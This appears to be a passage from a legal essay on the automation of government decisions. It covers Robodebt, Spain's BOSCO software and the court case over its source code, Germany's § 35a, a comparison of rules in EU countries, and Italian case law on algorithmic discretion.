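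Individual complaints also took a long time to stop the scheme. Tribunals outside the agency had the expertise to understand the calculations, but according to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's volume, they corrected only 0.05 per cent of wrong Robodebts, or one in 2,000. Few people had the money or the confidence to take a case to a tribunal, and Centrelink's printouts of debt calculations were full of acronyms and hard to follow. In Sweden's student aid programme, by contrast, case officers explained such differences in income and gave people an immediate chance to correct wrong information. Sweden also did not use Robodebt's unlawful calculation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations. Still, if Centrelink had written to Leah, "we assume you earned 1,000 dollars in each of these fortnights", she could have spotted the mistake herself.

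### BOSCO and the Spanish electricity discount

In Spain, the disputed errors concern the translation of the law into software. The *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households, which can include pensioners, people on low incomes and large families. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* puts its value at 85 euros a year for someone who earns less than 940 euros a month and 137 euros for someone who earns less than 470. In 2017 the government tightened the rules, required everyone to register again by the end of 2018, and introduced a program called BOSCO to check applications.

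People apply to their electricity company. As the Supreme Court judgment describes the process, an employee enters the details of the applicant and the other members of the household, and BOSCO checks these details against the legal requirements. BOSCO has access to tax, social security and other data that the company is not allowed to see. It returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. If BOSCO cannot complete the check, it gives the reason, and the applicant can supply documents. It does not explain a red flag for failing the requirements. The applicant can complain to the consumer authorities but cannot find out which requirement they failed.

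AlgorithmWatch reports that by the registration deadline, close to 1.5 million people had received approval and more than half a million a refusal. Without automation, these roughly two million decisions would have required many officials. The previous scheme had reached 2.4 million people, and an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria for the new one.

The Spanish foundation Civio, which investigates public institutions, began to suspect the software after dozens of people called to say that they had wrongly received a refusal. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) explains that the foundation then asked the ministry for documents about BOSCO and found in them that the program rejected eligible applicants. It alleged two errors in particular:

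- BOSCO refused the discount to some widows who were entitled to it. In AlgorithmWatch's example, a widowed pensioner applies on the basis of low income. Her income is too high for that route, but she may still qualify because of her status. BOSCO rejected her without considering the second route.
- BOSCO asked large families for a form of consent that the legal rules did not require.

The first looks like the mistake with alternative conditions, because the law offered two ways to qualify and the program stopped after checking one. The second adds a condition the law does not contain, so a family could meet every legal requirement and still fail.

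Nobody has published a reliable count of the people these errors affected. Civio blames the low number of recipients on the complicated procedure and lack of information as well as the software. AlgorithmWatch attributes only some of the half million refusals to BOSCO. Correcting the program could not help the many households that never apply. In September 2026, CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* still found that more than half of the households entitled to the discount did not receive it.

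### The judgment on BOSCO's source code

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which the council considered protected by copyright. Civio went to court and lost twice, in 2021 and 2024.

The first court thought the documents Civio already had were enough. One explained what the program does and how, and the other listed typical applicants and the program's response to each. The court reasoned that anyone could see from these how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, so it dismissed the allegation of errors as unfounded. Yet Civio said it had found the errors in the ministry's documents. It has since published both files, as Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* shows, so readers can compare them.

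The lower courts also regarded BOSCO as a mere tool. In their view, an administrative body made the decision, and a person could challenge it on legal grounds without seeing the code. This argument would be convincing if an official had examined the case and written down reasons. But BOSCO gave the applicant a red flag, and nobody in the process knew more than that.

Security was the other main objection. A government report warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to access applicants' personal data, including whether someone has a disability or is a victim of gender-based violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code validating electricity* (2024) notes that the report also warned that someone might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

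On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the source code. It agreed with the government that BOSCO is neither an administrative act nor a regulation and that copyright protects it. But it pointed out that companies simply pass on BOSCO's result, so in practice the program determines who gets the discount. The judges weighed the objections against the public interest in checking whether the code follows the law.

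The judges gave copyright little weight because it exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and here the state had written the program itself to carry out a public task. They added that the government could reduce the risk of misuse by, for example, making Civio sign an undertaking to use the code only for limited purposes.

The judges observed that the experts' security warning applied to the source code of any program. If that warning were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of public software. Disclosure can also make software safer, because outsiders may find weaknesses that its authors missed, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. This reasoning is a good answer to a general refusal, but it would be less persuasive against evidence of a specific weakness in BOSCO. The judges accepted that confidentiality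 can prevail when the circumstances of a case require it.

The judges also disagreed with the first court about the documents. They held that a description of how a program is supposed to work cannot establish exactly what it does, so checking whether BOSCO complies with the law requires the code. They stressed that errors are hard to detect without reasons for each refusal, and that automation multiplies any error. Spain also had no independent authority to supervise such programs at the time. The case was about access, so the judges did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone.

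Reading the code could reveal some mistakes, such as the missing route for widows, but not others, such as an outdated entry in a tax database. To find the second kind, applicants need to see the data and reasons in their own case, which the judgment did not require BOSCO to provide. According to Civio's management report for 2025, the government had still not delivered the code by the end of that year, more than seven years after the original request.

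## When full automation is justified: rules that leave no choice

Robodebt used a calculation that the law did not allow, and BOSCO allegedly left out a legal route to the discount. Neither case shows whether anything is wrong with a program that applies the right rule to the right data. Many administrative lawyers argue that there is little problem with such a program where the law leaves the authority no choice about the result.

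### The argument from bound decisions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a bound decision, the law fixes the result once the authority knows the facts.
2. A rule-based system can apply such rules correctly.
3. An official who took part would therefore add no judgment, only delay and the risk of error.
4. So the authority may automate the decision fully, and this may even be better for equal treatment.

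A town's rules may require it to renew a parking permit for anyone who lives in the zone, owns a car and has no other permit. If the registers confirm that a resident meets all three conditions, an official reviewing his file can only approve the renewal, because a refusal would be unlawful. Waiting for her review could delay his permit by three weeks for no benefit, and she could wrongly refuse it if she misread his address.

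Italy's Council of State accepted part of this reasoning in 1995. As Primerano recounts, it allowed authorities to use computers partly because machines, unlike people, do not lose concentration during repetitive tasks. A program also treats applicants equally, whereas two officials may interpret the same provision differently. This consistency has little value, however, if the program applies the provision incorrectly.

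All three premises are about getting the right result. An official might also matter for other reasons, for example because people have a right to be heard or to have a human decide their case. Objections based on these rights would remain even if the program never made a mistake.

### Facts that need assessment

A law can fix the result even when the facts are hard to establish. Suppose a law grants 2,000 euros to every household whose home a certain flood submerged or made damp. The authority has no choice about who gets the money or how much. But someone still has to work out whether the damp in a cellar came from the flood or an old pipe, which may take a visit and a plumber's opinion.

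For this reason, German scholars do not consider every bound decision suitable for full automation, according to Buoso in *La pubblica amministrazione in Germania nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. They exclude decisions that require a complex investigation, such as hygiene checks. Procedures in which third parties take part or other authorities give an opinion may also be unsuitable. The decisions they consider suitable include child benefit, simple fines, identity documents, residents' parking permits and the most straightforward building permits. For most of these, a register or a measuring device can supply the facts.

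A defender of the argument can reply that this point narrows it without refuting it. Nobody claims that a program can inspect a cellar, but millions of decisions require no inspection. The argument therefore applies to fewer cases than the term "bound decision" suggests.

The facts in a register may themselves come from an assessment. For example, a disability register may contain a percentage that a doctor estimated. A program that grants a reserved parking space to everyone above 50 per cent makes no assessment of its own, but it relies on the doctor's. That seems fair only if the person had a chance to challenge the doctor's estimate or can still do so.

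Automation also makes applicants do part of the investigation. In the online procedure that Buoso describes, people log in, choose a service and enter their data, and the system flags anything missing or implausible. The legal procedure begins only when they submit the application. If the form stops someone before that point, they have no pending application and no refusal to challenge, so the form should let people submit unusual applications even when the system flags them.

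### Vague terms and unforeseen cases

The claim that software can apply the rules correctly is weakest where the rules are vague. Suppose the law obliges an authority to refuse a licence to any "unreliable" trader. No register has a field for reliability, so somebody has to decide whether two late tax returns and an old conviction make a trader unreliable.

In German law, a vague term does not usually give the authority a margin of assessment. The courts normally review the term's application in full and can replace the authority's view with their own, as they can with any bound decision. They leave the authority the last word only in exceptional groups of cases, such as exam marks, evaluations of civil servants, the judgments of certain expert committees, and forecasts of environmental or health risks. The decision on the trader can therefore be legally bound, leaving the official no choice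 between lawful outcomes, and still require judgment, which the parking decision did not.

An authority can make a vague term precise before any case arrives. For instance, it could define traders as unreliable if they have owed more than 5,000 euros in tax for over a year. Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, describes a bill based on this idea that the Estonian government proposed in 2022. The bill generally rules out full automation where an authority must interpret a vague term or use discretion. It makes an exception if a public internal act precisely defines the term or the scope of the discretion and the authority publishes the algorithm. The bill still excludes self-learning algorithms that could change their own parameters.

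Such a definition makes the term computable, but writing it requires a choice, and the definition doesn't settle what the law means. If a court later holds that a trader who is paying off a tax debt in instalments is reliable, the authority will have refused every such trader unlawfully.

Unforeseen cases raise a similar problem, although an official can improve on the program's decision only if the law requires a different one. For example, the law might count adopted children from the day they move in, while the program counts them only once the court order reaches the register.

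A good system can pass cases it cannot decide to an official, but only when the program can detect the problem, such as a missing tax return or two contradictory addresses. It cannot detect missing information in a case that looks ordinary. If a family's adopted child moved in last week, the program may have the same data as it would for a family without that child. Only the family knows that something is missing, so they must have a way to report it.

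### The right to be heard

An authority must normally hear people before it decides against them. A program can store what they write, but it cannot consider an argument its designers did not expect. The objection is therefore that full automation reduces the hearing to a formality.

An applicant who gets everything they asked for has little need for a hearing. According to Jančát, Austrian law lets an authority decide without an oral hearing if the documents establish the facts and the decision fully satisfies the applicant. Full automation is therefore much easier to defend for grants than for refusals.

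For unfavourable decisions, the best response is to hold the hearing at a later stage. When an Austrian authority fines a driver on the basis of a photograph, the driver can object within a set period without giving reasons. The objection cancels the fine, and an ordinary procedure follows. Similarly, in Hungary, a person can demand a full procedure within five days of receiving an automated decision that cannot be appealed.

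The Austrian rule is generous because drivers do not have to show what went wrong, which matters when they don't know how the authority reached its result. But a later hearing helps only those who react in time, and five days is very short for someone who is in hospital or needs a translation. A driver who does nothing pays a fine, perhaps wrongly, whereas a tenant who does nothing about a lost housing benefit could end up in arrears. So a later hearing seems adequate for small fines, but for the loss of an income it would at least have to come before the payments stop.

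Buoso also cites a practical objection from a German critic, who expects full automation to cause a steep rise in appeals, which would cancel out the savings. Whether this happens probably depends on the quality of the reasons given for each decision. Someone who can see that the income limit was 27,000 euros and that they earned 27,400 has little to gain from an appeal.

### The claim to a human decision-maker

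Some scholars think people are owed a human decision-maker even if the program decides correctly and someone hears their objections. In Italy this idea is called *riserva di umanità*, the "reservation of humanity". The legal scholar Gallone, cited by Primerano, argues that authorities may use machines for work that people used to do, but that the legal order rests on the value of the person, which sets an absolute limit to excessive or total digitalisation. Rossa, in *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica*, proposes the idea as a guiding criterion for public authorities that use AI. In Germany, Moch (2025), in *Algorithms as Judges*, argues similarly from the constitutional guarantee of human dignity that the state must not treat people as mere objects, so decision-making must not become completely depersonalised.

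The claim has some intuitive force, because an official can understand what losing a home means and can be asked to explain herself. But in a bound decision, she may not let her sympathy change the result. If she spends ten seconds on the file and clicks "confirm", it is hard to see how this is more respectful to the applicant than an automated decision with clear reasons.

German law also has older examples of decisions that no human makes in the individual case. Traffic light signals are legally binding orders to drivers, and Berlin installed its first traffic light in 1924. Some permits also count as granted if the authority does not answer in time. Buoso reports that scholars cite this rule on permits as a precedent for separating an administrative decision from human will.

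These precedents are weaker than they look because neither is much like a letter refusing a sick person a benefit. A permit that counts as granted gives the applicant what they wanted, and a red light involves no judgment of anyone's circumstances. Buoso also mentions a concern among German scholars that people may be less willing to accept a result if the procedure involves less communication. That concern would apply to correct refusals as well.

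Several legal systems, including those of France and Latvia, compromise by letting a program make a decision but not rule on a challenge to it. The Estonian bill would also let people who object to an algorithmic decision contact the authority, which would have to collect and analyse the objections. Leaving challenges to a human meets the claim to a human decision-maker where it matters most, provided the reviewer really examines the case.

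Primerano quotes Article 30 of Italy's public procurement code, which goes further. It requires human involvement that can control, validate or overturn an automated decision "in any case", with no exception for bound decisions. So in Italian procurement law, the argument for fully automating bound decisions fails even if all its premises are true.

### Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act

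Germany has turned a cautious version of the argument into a general rule. Since 1 January 2017, § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative decision entirely by automatic devices only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

The rule was added to the Act as part of a tax reform, because Germany tries to keep its tax, social security and general procedural codes parallel. Buoso notes that the parliamentary committee said it wanted to make clear that a machine-issued decision is legally an administrative decision, to confine full automation to suitable procedures, and to let lawmakers choose those procedures. Some critics thought the rule unnecessary, since courts had already accepted such decisions. In 2010, for example, the Federal Administrative Court dealt with motorway signs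 whose speed limits change automatically with traffic and weather.

#### Authorisation by a legal provision

Under Section 35a, an authority may automate a procedure only if lawmakers have added a separate provision for it. Jančát's example is the Federal Travel Expenses Act, which allows fully automated decisions on the expenses of federal civil servants, judges and soldiers.

Germany's household fee for public broadcasting shows how the requirement works. Before a special provision applied, some people challenged their automated fee notices under § 35a. According to Buoso, the courts avoided the problem by treating the notices as only partly automated, which older rules already allowed. Lawmakers then added a provision to the broadcasting treaty, and Moch reports that an administrative court in Bremen relied on it in February 2025 to uphold fully automated notices.

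It is less clear what kind of provision is enough. The committee apparently had acts of parliament in mind, but the word in the text, *Rechtsvorschrift*, also covers federal, state and municipal regulations. Buoso worries that an administration might then choose procedures for automation because it is short of staff. German scholars tend to exclude rules made by an individual authority, and some would require a statute. Excluding such rules makes sense, because otherwise an authority could give itself permission.

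#### No discretion and no margin of assessment

The drafters of § 35a could have written "bound decision" but used two negatives instead. Buoso argues that the two wordings differ in meaning. In the trader's case, for example, courts fully review how the term "unreliable" is applied, so the wording of § 35a does not exclude the decision from full automation, however hard it would be to program.

Some powers are discretionary on paper but leave only one lawful outcome in a particular case. For example, an authority "may" order an owner to secure a dangerous balcony, but if the balcony is about to fall onto a busy pavement, the authority has to act. German lawyers say that its discretion has shrunk to zero, and some of them think § 35a then allows full automation. Others disagree because the law still grants the authority discretion. The stricter view seems better in a case like this, because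 somebody must weigh the danger against the owner's interests to establish that only one outcome is lawful. A program that did this weighing would be exercising discretion, which § 35a does not allow.

Scholars also disagree about the reason for the limit. Some think it reflects the state of technology, since only a program with fixed rules can apply legal criteria in a traceable way. Others think it ensures that a human being, the judge, can check every part of an automated decision, since courts cannot fully review discretion or a margin of assessment.

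Which explanation is right will matter more as AI improves. If the limit is about technology, lawmakers could relax it once machines can explain how they weigh interests, but if it is about judicial review, better machines would give them no reason to. The second explanation fits the text well, because § 35a excludes exactly the decisions in which courts leave the authority some freedom. But Buoso points out that the committee's report never mentions full review as the criterion.

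#### The duty to consider what the program would miss

When lawmakers added § 35a, they also added a sentence to § 24, which requires authorities to investigate the facts. Under the new sentence, an authority that uses automatic devices to issue decisions must consider factual statements by the person concerned if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not have picked them up.

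The application form therefore needs a free-text field, and the software must let an official step in at any time. In the child supplement example, the register did not yet show the birth of Marko's baby. Under § 24 he could report the birth in this field. The system would then have to hold back the refusal until an official had looked at the birth certificate and corrected the number of children.

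Section 24 thus directly addresses unusual cases that the program processes as ordinary ones, but it covers only facts, not legal arguments. It would not help someone who thinks the authority has misunderstood the word "household". It also depends on the person knowing what to write, and Marko may leave out his baby because he assumes the state already knows from the hospital's report of the birth. The duty would work much better if the form showed him the line "children under 18: 1" before he submitted it.

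The Act's older exceptions for automated decisions, which date from 1976, let authorities skip the hearing and, depending on the circumstances of the case, leave out the reasons. Most of the scholars Buoso cites oppose extending these exceptions to full automation. They argue that a chance to respond is especially important when no official sees the file, and that the exception on reasons made sense only for the rudimentary computers of the time.

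#### What happens if an authority breaks the rule

No court had ruled on a breach of § 35a when Buoso wrote, but scholars had worked out the likely consequences. If an authority automates a bound decision without a provision that permits it, the decision is unlawful but not void. A court would not annul it if the breach obviously had no influence on the result. The result of a bound decision is usually the same whoever makes it, so the authorisation requirement has little effect in the cases lawmakers wrote it for. If the authority had discretion and no such provision, scholars consider the decision void.

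§ 35a serves as a warning to lawmakers, but Parliament can depart from it in a later statute because the Administrative Procedure Act is an ordinary law, not part of the constitution.

#### The separate rules for tax and social security

The parallel rules for tax and social security are looser. Neither requires a further provision for the particular procedure, so the authorities can automate decisions directly under their own codes. Both codes also have their own version of the duty in § 24.

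Jančát states that the need for discretion does not, in principle, prevent full automation in tax matters. Moch considers discretion excluded in effect, because the tax rule applies to bound assessments, in which the law leaves no choice. The disagreement may partly reflect a difference between law and practice, since most tax assessments are calculations anyway.

In social security, an authority may fully automate a decision only if there is no reason for its staff to deal with the individual case. Jančát takes this to exclude discretionary decisions and bound decisions with complicated facts or law. This test is better than the one in § 35a in one respect, because it would catch the damp cellar case. However, somebody has to notice the reason for involving staff, and at first only the program processes the file.

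### How other countries draw the line

Jančát compared eleven EU countries in 2025 and found that eight allow full automation, five under a general rule and three only in particular fields.

| Country | Where the law allows full automation | Is discretion excluded? | Special safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (general code) | Where a further provision permits it | Yes, and any margin of assessment | Duty to consider facts the program would miss |
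| Hungary | Generally for electronic applications; otherwise where a special rule permits it | Yes | Full procedure on request if no appeal is possible |
| France | Individual decisions, except on administrative appeals | No | Notice, explanation, control over the algorithm, no sensitive data |
| Spain | Administrative procedures in general | No | Named bodies for supervising the system and for appeals |
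| Sweden | Administrative procedures in general | No | None |
| Austria | Certain tax matters and student grants | Discretion limits automation | None |
| Estonia | Certain decisions on taxes, environmental fees and unemployment insurance | Yes | None |
| Latvia | Certain traffic and tax offences, property tax notices | Depends on the special law | For the offences: explanation, and no automated decision on appeals |

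Hungary's conditions come closest to the argument from bound decisions. They exclude discretion and also require that the authority has the necessary data or can obtain them automatically, and that nobody with opposing interests takes part. These conditions deal with disputed facts better than a test based only on discretion.

Sweden has the shortest rule. Under § 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, a decision can be made by one official, by several officials together, or automatically. Swedish authorities had been automating decisions since the 1970s, and lawmakers added the reference to automation in 2017 only to remove doubts. They wanted procedural law to be technology-neutral, with the same rules for people and machines. This sometimes produces odd results, such as a duty to name the responsible official in a decision that no official made.

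Swedish law sets no special limit on automation, but authorities must still establish the facts and give sufficient reasons. An authority cannot lawfully let a program weigh one applicant's interests against another's if the program's output does not show why one outweighed the other. The ordinary rules therefore exclude much of what § 35a excludes expressly. The main difference is that a Swedish authority first judges for itself whether it may automate a decision, and a court may correct that judgment years later.

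Spain's definition of automated action likewise does not exclude discretionary decisions. Article 41 of its public sector law instead requires an authority to name in advance the body responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system, and the body responsible for the decision if it is appealed. But BOSCO shows that knowing which body is responsible is of limited use to people who are not told why they were refused.

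France regulates the software more than the type of decision. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain the main rules on request. It must also understand the system well enough to explain in detail how the system handled an individual case. In 2018 the Constitutional Council approved these requirements and held that authorities may not rely on machine learning without human control. A transparent points system for a discretionary grant could therefore be lawful in France but not under § 35a. In practice, the French requirements have discouraged full automation, and partly automated procedures such as Parcoursup, the platform for university applications, are more common.

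The remaining three countries, Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic, had no general permission in September 2025. A 2021 Polish provision lets authorities settle cases with automatically generated documents that carry an electronic seal. Its wording could cover full automation, but scholars and authorities interpret it more narrowly because it has no safeguards. The Czech parliament was discussing a bill to allow automated steps in general, except in appeal decisions and cases that call for an official's judgment. Estonia's bill had not passed either.

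Jančát wrote his comparison for Slovakia, which has no provision for full automation. Its constitution lets state bodies act only as the law provides, so authorities can automate only parts of a procedure. Yet a 2019 government strategy envisages the automated assessment of applications by 2030. In 2021 the Slovak Constitutional Court objected to the tax administration's automated risk assessment of businesses because it lacked a legal basis, whether or not an assessment led to a decision. Jančát recommends a general statutory rule with special safeguards and, at least at first, limits on where authorities may use full automation. He also suggests considering a ban on it where authorities have discretion.

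### Whether a specific statute is necessary

Slovakia's constitution makes the answer fairly clear, but Italian lawyers disagree about it. Italy's general law on administrative procedure only requires authorities to use digital tools to become more efficient.

Some scholars argue that an authority may replace an official with a program only if a statute expressly allows it. They point out that the principle of legality covers how an authority acts as well as what it may do, and that the Italian law refers to the "modality" of administrative action. They see the use of a program in place of an official as a new way of exercising public power, which only parliament can introduce.

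Another group regards the choice of software as a matter of internal organisation. They reason that an authority does not need a statute to move files from one department to another, so it should not need one to give them to a program. Primerano defends a version of this view, arguing that a law which gives an authority a power implicitly allows it to use suitable tools. In his view, the authority automates the exercise of its power but is not itself replaced, and an express statute would be necessary only if the algorithm actually replaced it.

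Jančát reports that Galetta takes a middle position. She accepts organisational autonomy as a basis for automating parts of a procedure, such as receiving applications or notifying people of decisions, but not for full automation.

The administrative court for the Veneto region issued judgment no. 1845/2025 on 21 October 2025. Primerano cites it for the principle that automated decision-making must have a legal basis, and for the view that algorithms may have a role at every stage of a procedure, including the decision. The two points are compatible, since a court can require a legal basis and still accept automation. They do not settle how specific that basis must be, and Primerano still thinks general provisions suffice.

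The organisational view is most plausible for bound decisions, because the result should be the same with or without the program. Courts in Germany and Sweden accepted automated decisions on similar grounds before 2017. But full automation also changes when people are heard, what data they must enter and what happens if a register is wrong. These changes affect citizens directly, so they are hard to describe as internal. EU data protection law also weighs against this view, because it generally restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Primerano answers that people play a decisive role in administrative procedures, so the decisions are not solely automated. That may be true of many procedures, but not of a case in which no person takes part.

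A general provision like Sweden's easily provides a legal basis, but parliament never considers whether a particular procedure is suitable. The German approach requires lawmakers to do so each time, which is slower. This seems excessive for a parking permit, but when people live on a benefit, a parliamentary debate about the data and the exceptions is probably worth the delay.

### Conditions for full automation

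- **Reliable data establish every relevant fact: widely accepted.** Hungary writes a similar condition into its law, and German scholars exclude cases with complex facts.
- **The program follows the law, and the authority can trace each step: widely accepted.** The duty to give reasons requires this even in countries without special rules on software.
- **The law leaves no discretion: disputed.** Germany's general code, Hungary and Estonia require it, while Spain, Sweden and France have no such general limit.
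- **The rules contain no vague terms: disputed.** Section 35a excludes a margin of assessment but not every vague term, and Estonia's bill would allow terms that the authority has publicly defined.
- **People can report facts that the program would miss, and an official considers them: widely accepted in principle.** Countries differ on whether this must happen before the decision or can wait until afterwards.
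- **The person receives reasons they can understand: widely accepted.** Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has held that a system's limited capacity does not excuse poor reasons.
- **A named authority answers for the decision: widely accepted.** Spain and Latvia require this expressly.
- **A human being decides on any challenge: widely accepted.** French and Latvian law forbid fully automated decisions on certain appeals, and the Czech bill would do the same.
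- **A statute permits automation of the particular procedure: disputed.** The options range from a provision for each procedure to a general clause or the authority's power to organise itself.
- **The person can insist on a human decision-maker from the start: disputed.** Italy's procurement code requires human involvement in every automated decision, whereas most of the countries that Jančát compared allow at least some decisions without it.

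## Discretion exercised in advance, in the design of the algorithm

Germany's general code excludes discretion from full automation (§ 35a), but many Italian lawyers think an authority can automate a decision even where the law gives it a choice. The authority has to make that choice once, when it designs the algorithm, and write it into the program instead of choosing in each case. This is called anticipated discretion. On this view, automation moves discretion from the official who handles the file to the people who design the system.

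Authorities made choices in advance long before they used software. Primerano points out that Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure requires authorities to publish their criteria before they award grants or subsidies. Once the criteria are precise enough, either a clerk with a calculator or a computer program can rank the applicants. Authorities increasingly generate such rankings automatically.

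### Ranking applicants by need

Suppose a law gives a town money to help tenants and tells it to award grants "by need", without defining need. The town decides that a low income, a large family and a high rent all indicate need. It gives each applicant up to ten points for each:

- **Income:** 10 points, less one for every 200 euros of monthly income.
- **Family size:** 2 points for each member of the household.
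- **Rent:** 1 point for every 100 euros of monthly rent.

Nora lives alone on 800 euros a month and pays 400 euros in rent. Pavel's household of four has an income of 1,600 euros and pays 900 euros in rent. The town has one grant left.

| | Nora | Pavel |
|---|---|---|
| Income points | 6 | 2 |
| Family points | 2 | 8 |
| Rent points | 4 | 9 |
| Score if income counts for 60 per cent, family for 20 and rent for 20 | 3.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 4.8 | 1.2 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 4.6 |
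| Score if income counts for 50 per cent, family for 25 and rent for 25 | 3.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 4.5 | 1.0 + 2.0 + 2.25 = 5.25 |

Nora gets the grant if income counts for 60 per cent, but Pavel gets it if income counts for 50 per cent. If family and rent split the remainder equally, their ranking changes at an income weight of about 58 per cent. The word "need" does not determine which side of 58 per cent the town should choose. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so a court that checks only whether the town acted lawfully would probably accept either.

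The points scales matter as much as the weights, though a town council might debate the weights and leave the scales to whoever builds the spreadsheet. Suppose the town keeps the second set of weights but measures rent as a share of income, with one point for every 10 per cent. Nora spends half her income on rent and gets 5 points, while Pavel spends 56 per cent and gets 5.6. Nora is now ahead again, by 4.75 to 4.41.

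Once the town has settled all this, the program only calculates. The town has still chosen between people like Nora and people like Pavel, but without knowing either of them. This is an advantage of deciding early, because a councillor who wants to help Pavel cannot easily pick the weights that favour him until the applications arrive.

### How the Italian courts came to accept algorithms

The leading Italian cases are about teachers. In 2015 a law set up an extraordinary national recruitment plan, and software allocated the posts without human intervention. As Primerano recounts, several teachers had to teach subjects and age groups they had never taught. They had asked for upper secondary schools but got lower secondary ones, and all had to move to provinces far from home. Nobody disclosed how the system worked.

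Any such system has to rank considerations such as a teacher's score, preferred type of school and preferred province. The unwelcome postings could have come from a deliberate priority, a misreading of the law or a programming error. Without information about the system, the teachers could not tell which of these to challenge.

The first important ruling concerned access to the software behind a procedure for transferring teachers. The administration wanted to disclose only the instructions for the calculation. A private company had written the software in a programming language that neither the officials who used it nor the teachers it affected could readily understand. In March 2017 the administrative court for Lazio (judgment no. 3769) treated the source code as an administrative act and therefore granted full access to it. According to Previti, the court also accepted automation for bound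 decisions, because a program can follow their logic.

The same section of the court was much stricter a year later. In judgment no. 9224 of 10 September 2018, it allowed computers only an auxiliary role, and it issued three parallel judgments the same day. A commentator cited by Previti sums up the court's attitude as information technology serving people, not the other way round. When Galetta and Corvalán published their three levels in February 2019, they named this section of the court as the main source of limits on algorithmic decisions in Italy.

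Two months later, in judgment no. 2270 of 8 April 2019, the Council of State took a different view and welcomed automation because it saves time and prevents an official's carelessness or malice from affecting the result. It saw the greatest benefits in standardised procedures with many applications and objectively verifiable data. It required the program to contain a definite solution for every possible case. The teachers still won because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts, which the judges considered a defect in itself.

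The Lazio court did not fall into line at once. Previti lists further judgments against automation from May, July and September 2019.

In judgment no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, the Council of State accepted the use of algorithms in discretionary decisions as well as standardised procedures. It focused on how an authority builds the algorithm, including how it selects and combines the parameters and where the data come from. The judges did not think that mechanically applying the 1990 procedural law would address the risks, since that law is older than the technology. In judgment no. 881 of 4 February 2020, the Council added that an authority can exercise its discretion before the program runs, when it designs and defines the algorithm.

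The reasoning in these judgments broadened considerably in ten months. The reasoning of April 2019 supports a program that works with data that are certain, such as a date of birth or a registered address. The reasoning of February 2020 also supports the town's formula for need, whose weights are a political choice even if its data are certain.

### Knowability, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination

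The Council of State set conditions for its acceptance of algorithms. Primerano calls them the principles of algorithmic legality:

1. **Knowability.** People have a right to know that an automated process affects them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The information must also be comprehensible.
2. **Non-exclusivity.** If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. A human being must be able to check, confirm or overturn the result.
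3. **Non-discrimination.** The authority must use suitable mathematical and statistical procedures, and technical and organisational measures, to correct the causes of inaccurate data and minimise errors.

Knowability covers how the algorithm was developed as well as the finished formula. In its April 2019 judgment, the Council of State wanted people to be able to find out who created the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities they set and which data they considered relevant. Nora would need to know that rent counts in euros rather than as a share of income, because that choice lost her the grant under the second set of weights. The source code alone would be of little use to her, but an expert could use it to check whether the program follows the published formula.

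The third principle is necessary because a formula can apply the same weights to everyone and still put some people at a disadvantage. Suppose the town counts only the household members listed in its population register, and the register takes six months to add people who arrive from abroad. Families with recent arrivals would get too few points, even though nobody intended this and nationality is not part of the formula.

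Germany and France regulated automated decisions by statute, but in Italy the administrative courts acted first, drawing largely on European data protection law. Italian lawmakers then wrote the three principles into Article 30 of the 2023 public procurement code. This gives the principles a firmer basis, but only for public contracts.

The second principle is hard to reconcile with the Council of State's general enthusiasm. According to Primerano, its landmark judgments start from the premise that fully automated procedures leading directly to a final decision should be encouraged. But he also reports that the Council of State accepts algorithms only if the authority keeps effective powers of oversight, and that it rules out decisions based solely on automated mechanisms. One way to reconcile the two positions is to let the program produce the decision but require that a person be able to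 intervene. This leaves open whether someone must examine every case or only those in which a citizen objects.

More recent judgments have not relaxed this condition. Primerano cites the Lazio court's judgment no. 1895 of 2 February 2026 for what he calls the well-established view that an authority cannot completely delegate its decision-making power to an automated system, particularly where the case calls for evaluation or discretion. He lists the Council of State's judgment no. 5250 of 1 July 2026 among the latest decisions on minimum safeguards, which include full advance knowledge of the model and its criteria, and a competent authority that can verify the logic and lawfulness of the result. In Italy, anticipated discretion is therefore a reason to allow algorithms in discretionary decisions, but the authority must still involve an official.

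### The algorithm as a general administrative act

A general administrative act, such as the published criteria for a grant, sets out how to decide many future cases without settling any of them. Primerano agrees with the legal scholar Aristide Police that the technical rules in an algorithm perform the same function. An authority can structure even a discretionary choice rationally, so it can decide in advance how much weight certain facts and interests deserve. When it writes those weights into an algorithm, it is already exercising its power, so the safeguards that normally accompany that power must also apply at the design stage.

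Several Italian scholars, including Galetta, want safeguards that let people examine and contest an algorithm's logic while the authority is still designing it. A tenants' association could then argue that rent should count as a share of income before the town adopts the formula. This would be more useful than a hearing for Nora after the ranking is out, because changing the scale then would change everyone's place.

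Police also explains why the authority should publish its criteria early. Early publication lets people predict the result and judge the authority's performance against its own standards. Impartiality alone wouldn't require it. If the town fixed the weights in advance and revealed them only with the final decision, nobody could have adjusted them to favour an applicant.

The authority then has to be consistent. If Pavel scores 5.25 and the town gives the grant to someone with 5.0, he can cite the town's formula in court to challenge the decision. Primerano thinks the authority may depart from the underlying rule only to correct an anomaly in the system, so that the result better reflects the balance of interests the authority originally chose. But he also maintains that algorithmic standards do not prevent an authority from choosing the most appropriate solution in a specific case. These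 two claims are consistent only if "anomaly" includes an unusual case in which the formula works as designed but defeats its purpose. If the word covers only malfunctions, the authority has little discretion left.

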